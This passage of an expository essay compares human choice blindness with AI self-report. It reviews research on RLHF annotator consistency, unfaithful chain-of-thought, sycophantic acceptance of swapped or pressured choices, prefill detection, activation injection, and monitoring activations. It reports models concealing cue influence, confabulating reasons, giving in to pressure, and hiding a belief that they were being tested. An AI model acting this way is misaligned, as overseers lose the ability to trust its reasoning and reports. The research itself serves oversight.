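One objection to Wu's human experiment is that some participants may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet, as many did in the experiments by Grassi and colleagues. Wu replies that this makes no difference to training, because platforms collect only labels, and someone who notices an error without objecting leaves the same bad label as someone who misses it. This is correct only if something has already corrupted the label. A software fault could do so, and Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, whose correction changed the preferred answer in nearly half of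 all examples. Asking annotators to confirm their labels might not catch such a fault. Whether participants silently noticed the swaps also matters for the larger claim that people lack stable preferences, since someone who recognises the wrong answer evidently remembers which one they preferred.

### How consistent annotators are

Asking annotators to judge the same pair of answers twice, without deception, is a more direct test. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind, using answers an AI assistant might give when it can draw on stored information about the user. Ten people repeated their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons.

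Even someone who independently picks A on 80 per cent of occasions will agree with themselves only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while random choices between two answers would agree half the time. If all the pairs were equally clear, these annotators were about as consistent as the people in the worked example with unflipped labels, whose choices still produce a sizeable score gap. The sample is too small to conclude much more, and the true agreement rate could easily be below 60 per cent or above 75.

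Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets by comparing the scores each annotator gave to similar prompts. The median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 for more than half of such pairs in PRISM and about a third in PluriHarms. Some of these gaps may reflect real differences in what the annotators were judging, since the prompts were not identical. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The choice of annotators therefore matters, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily closer to what people want, because removing annotators also removes their values.

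Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be fairly stable when one answer is clearly better, and less stable for unfamiliar or value-laden questions. They also note that annotators can each be consistent while interpreting a question differently. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeating the questions would not reveal this difference, and averaging their labels would combine answers to two different questions.

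The way developers ask for a preference can also push many annotators in the same direction. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare the paths of a vehicle in a grid game, where it lost points for moving and earned them for reaching a goal. People could judge a path by the points it had collected so far or by how close its moves came to the best possible play. The researchers could shift people towards a particular standard by displaying the relevant quantities or by training people to use it. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some standards but not others.

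The points available in the game stayed the same throughout, so the same underlying goals produced different stated preferences. This is better evidence of a problem for RLHF than unreported swaps are, because every platform has to word its question somehow. But judging paths in a game is quite different from judging a chatbot's answers, and the experiments don't show how much wording would affect the latter.

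### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to measure how consistent people's answers are. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items in later sessions, rewording others and randomising the order of answers. Survey researchers have long used such checks, and the three-day retest shows that repeating items is practical. Developers could then give less weight to labels that fail these checks, but they would need to avoid discounting the answers of people who find a question difficult for good reasons.

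*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* keeps only the comparisons in which people called one answer "much better", because their slight preferences were less consistent on the retest. Strandberg and colleagues' experiments on opinions give this some support. Participants' average confidence was 70 and 77 out of 100 for the altered answers they corrected, and 56 and 58 for those they accepted. But dropping weak preferences discards what annotators know about close pairs, for which a reward model most needs human judgments. Weighting each preference by its reported strength would keep some of that information.

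Wu suggests asking annotators how confident they are, checking whether their choices are consistent across several answers, and having them state their criteria before they choose. Wu tested none of these suggestions. The timing of the stated criteria probably matters, since Strandberg and colleagues found that explaining an answer after accepting it moved people further towards it, even when they had not originally given that answer. Wu also warns against simply replacing annotators with AI judges, which often gave in to pressure in a separate test.

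Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose training annotators and wording questions so that people judge answers the way the learning algorithm assumes they do. Their experiments support this within a single task. When they trained people on one task and then gave them a different one, the training no longer had the intended effect, possibly because the procedure had tired them. Even where the approach works, it makes labels easier for the algorithm to interpret, but developers still have to decide whether people would want an AI system to follow the standard they are teaching.

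## Explanations that AI systems give of their own choices

Each shopper in the stocking study chose only once, so nobody can tell whether position influenced any particular shopper. With an AI model, researchers can ask the same question again with one detail changed and see whether the answer changes. They can also edit the record of the model's earlier replies, or its internal state, and compare the model's account of itself with the change they made.

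### Hidden causes

In an early test of this kind, Turpin and colleagues planted cues in questions, such as a suggestion that a particular answer was correct (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023). When a cue swayed the models' answers, their explanations did not mention it.

Many newer models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. Developers read it to check what a model is doing, so they need it to include whatever shaped the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that anyone can download, most of them from 2026. The questions covered contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and came with a cue to the user's views. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in material the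 model had apparently retrieved with a tool, such as the user's emails. Some cues summarized the user's views, while others left the model to infer them.

Among answers that agreed with the cue, all 15 models stated more often that they were tailoring the answer when the cue was in the user's message. The gap between the two locations ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model also stated this more often when the cue spelled out the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. To test this, the researchers used a different measure, the percentage of all cued answers in which the model followed the cue without stating its decision to do so. The difference in that percentage between the two locations changed by at most 7 points in any model.

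These results show less hidden influence than they might seem to. Each question had two sides and a cue for each, so an answer that ignored the cue could still match it by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out questions on which the model took a firm position without any cue. But answers matched the cue only 43 to 58 per cent of the time, so some of the matches may still be chance. The study also used a strict standard for admitting the influence. A chain of thought that noted the user's politics and then argued for the same side counted only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer.

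Leaving out an influence is also different from being wrong about it. The interviewers in the stocking study asked shoppers directly whether the position of the stockings had affected their choice, and the shoppers said it had not. Planted-cue tests, by contrast, mostly measure whether models mention the cue without being asked about it.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four small models, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, choose between pairs of options that differed on four attributes and name the attribute that had mattered most. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each model gave each attribute from its choices, much as Morris and colleagues did with people, and used the weights to predict new choices. The predictions were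 right 80.4 per cent of the time, but the models named the attribute with the most estimated influence in only 61.0 per cent of cases.

The second figure makes the models look worse than they were. Freedman and Toni compared the named attribute with the one that best supported the *predicted* choice. Whenever the prediction was wrong, they counted a model as mistaken even if it gave a good reason for its actual choice. This could account for about half of the mismatches. In a further analysis based on the actual choices, the mismatch rate was 42 per cent where the top two attributes were nearly tied and 11 per cent where one clearly dominated.

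The models still made some errors, tending to name an attribute that affected their choice but not the one that affected it most. In 314 cases where the named and inferred attributes differed, removing the inferred attribute from the descriptions changed the model's choice 59 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the named one.

Models can also learn to report more accurately how heavily they weigh each factor in a choice. Plunkett and colleagues trained two models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 5,000 example choices by 100 fictional characters. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos according to five weights that the researchers had drawn at random and never stated. When asked how heavily they weighed each attribute in choosing for these characters, the trained models gave answers that correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights estimated from their new choices. Before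 this training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a condo can't explain the result. After further training on examples of correct reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters outside those examples.

Plunkett and colleagues point out that this is close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people, though people reached that figure without any training in self-report. The figures also measure slightly different things, because the one for people averages correlations within each person, while the ones for models pool attributes from all the scenarios.

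Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected. Learning to choose like Macbeth may simply have made the models more likely to describe Macbeth's priorities correctly. The training in self-report also improved the models' reports about characters they had never practised on, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. But the weights behind those choices weren't random, so a model could have guessed many of them from what people usually want.

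Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outside observers would help to settle this. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a version of it on AI models. They first collected odd behaviours and tested what caused them. Gemma 3, for example, misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors. The researchers then trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. They trained each model on data about itself and, in a separate run, on data about the other.

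An outside predictor predicted a model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. The models had learned something true about their own behaviour from training, but there was no sign that they had access to information the outside predictor lacked. Larger models might do better, since both models tested are small and earlier studies disagree.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain themselves with theories they share with those around them. Language models learn from text that contains many such theories and many examples of people explaining their choices, so a model can produce a plausible reason whether or not it has any access to how it chose. If a model's false explanation resembles a person's, the resemblance may come from the text it learned from rather than from a similar failure of self-knowledge.

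### Swapped choices

Some developers use AI models instead of human annotators to compare answers. Wu ran an experiment on human annotators and also tested whether these AI judges would accept as their own a choice they had not made. Fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 each picked the better answer in 200 pairs and gave reasons. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer, and asked what made that answer stronger.

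Nine of the models accepted the false statement at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33.0 per cent of the time. Some cases closely resemble the face experiment. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called one answer unhelpful and repetitive, then was told that it had preferred that answer and praised it as focused, clear and relevant.

However, the models had a much easier task than people did. Someone holding the wrong photograph can only compare it with a memory, while the models could reread their original choices and reasons in the conversation. Wu made the task harder by having the models first reply with only a label for the chosen answer. Acceptance of false statements then rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models still caught nearly every false statement.

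Wu concludes that some models detect the false statement by shallow text matching rather than by monitoring themselves. That may be right, but the label was still in the conversation, so even DeepSeek-R1 had a correct record of its choice when it accepted the false statement. It may have failed to consult the record, or it may have treated the user's statement as a correction and gone along with it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Models, like people, were also more likely to accept the false statement when their original preference was weak, but both explanations predict this.

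In another condition, Wu's message correctly stated the model's answer but openly pressed it to change its mind. Among the thirteen models whose results were unaffected by a flaw in the procedure, the median model gave in 91.4 per cent of the time. This is sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with the user whatever the merits. It isn't choice blindness, because nobody misled the models about what they had chosen. Models that had corrected nearly every calm misstatement of their choices, and so could evidently retrieve them, still gave in. They resemble people who noticed a swap and said nothing more than people who missed it.

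Rereading doesn't help if someone has falsified the transcript. This can be done with a prefill, text that someone else writes into an AI model's side of a conversation as if the model had produced it. A prefill can alter the record of a model's answers, much as the clipboard trick altered people's survey answers. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected simple preference questions, such as whether the model would choose indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the opposite option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. After the model had continued from there, they asked it whether someone else had written any of its text.

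Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, identified between 9 and 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where they were. It never identified its own text as inserted. Wang and colleagues treat the detection rates as a lower bound, since the model identified 95 per cent of insertions into its reasoning with stronger prompting.

In 25 per cent of cases where the inserted text was in its reasoning, and 28 per cent where it was an earlier turn, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference without identifying the insertion. When asked, Opus 4.5 attributed the inserted text to itself. A model with a stable preference may arrive at the same preference again as it continues, without detecting the insertion, so these returns are not clear evidence of covert detection.

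The opposite happened when the inserted text was the start of an answer. In 28 per cent of those cases, Opus 4.5 went along with the inserted preference and then, when asked, said the text was not its own. Some participants in the photograph experiment by Grassi and colleagues did much the same with swapped pictures.

### Altered inner states

Researchers can change what people see in human experiments but not what they remember intending, whereas in an AI model they can change something closer to the intention itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) altered several Claude models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Certain patterns of activations tend to go with particular concepts, so adding the pattern for "bread" makes the model process text as if the concept of bread were active.

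In one experiment, Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence. He prefilled an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study, normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey added the "bread" pattern to the activations from before the reply, the model said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern only at the later question did not have this effect. The model was apparently checking the reply against its earlier activations, not just judging from the text whether "bread" was a likely reply.

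Lindsey's experiment is the closest parallel to choice blindness in an AI model, since the model accepts a word it did not choose and explains why it chose it. But a person who accepts the wrong face overlooks or overrides a memory that could have corrected them, whereas Lindsey's model relied on a false record of what it had been about to say. Its claim to have meant the word was false, but it did depend on the model's internal state. The reason it gave for choosing the word may have had no basis in that state.

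Lindsey sets out several tests that a self-report must pass to count as introspective. It must be accurate. It must also be grounded, which means that it depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have produced a different report. If a model calls itself a language model because it was trained to say so, the report is accurate but not grounded. The third test is internality, which requires that the state not influence the report through the model's own written output. A model's report that it is thinking about bread fails this test if the model inferred this from its own repeated mentions of bread. Similarly, a person who learns from a mirror that they are angry has not introspected.

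Lindsey told models that a researcher might insert a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 reported an insertion and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it made no false reports in 100 trials without an insertion. On successful trials it reported the insertion before it had written anything related to the concept, so it can't have inferred the insertion from its own words. Lindsey cautions that the model's other descriptions, such as a remark that the thought stood out unnaturally, may be confabulated.

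If something pushes a model to say "love", the model may answer that it is thinking about love without having recognised anything about itself. Lindsey therefore adds a fourth test for introspection, that the model must register the fact about its state internally before putting it into words, but acknowledges that the experiments don't show this directly.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that a model can report an insertion without correctly naming the inserted concept. They repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on where in the network they made the insertion, Qwen reported up to 53.9 per cent of insertions but named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time. Its wrong answers had little to do with the inserted concept. About three quarters of its 4,733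 wrong names were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is, and then fill in a common, concrete word. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people supply plausible content for processes they can't observe. They think the models name the correct concept because the inserted pattern steers them towards talking about it. Correct naming in Qwen fell sharply when they stopped the insertion before the model began its reply, which supports this explanation. Lindsey kept the insertion going throughout the reply, so some of the 20 per cent may reflect the same steering. However, Claude may work differently from Qwen, and steering towards a word wouldn't explain why Opus 4.1 reported an insertion before naming the concept.

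A yes from Qwen is not enough to show that it has noticed an inserted thought. Insertions at many points in the network made it as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had received one itself. At points where this problem was small, Qwen still said yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it detected a feeling of having hands. It said yes more often when asked about its own inserted thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald think that some of the detection is real.

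### Reading activations directly

Written explanations may be less informative in newer models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on ways to monitor activations directly, including by translating them into text.

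*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone, and training improves both until the reconstruction is close. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model believed that someone was testing it but did not say so. The descriptions come from a language model and could be wrong, but the researchers checked their findings by other methods. In the December update, Lindsey calls this kind of translation promising but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

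The descriptions also seem to be better at showing what a model is representing than why it acts. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 transcripts of other models' behaviour and asked it to predict whether particular edits to the prompt would change that behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools for reading activations, including this one, than with the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but they explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson similarly distinguished mental content from mental process in people.

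When researchers can change a suspected cause and run the model again, they don't need to rely on either kind of description. This test is much harder when the suspected cause is an unspoken belief, such as the model's belief that someone is testing it, because no simple edit to the prompt removes only that belief.
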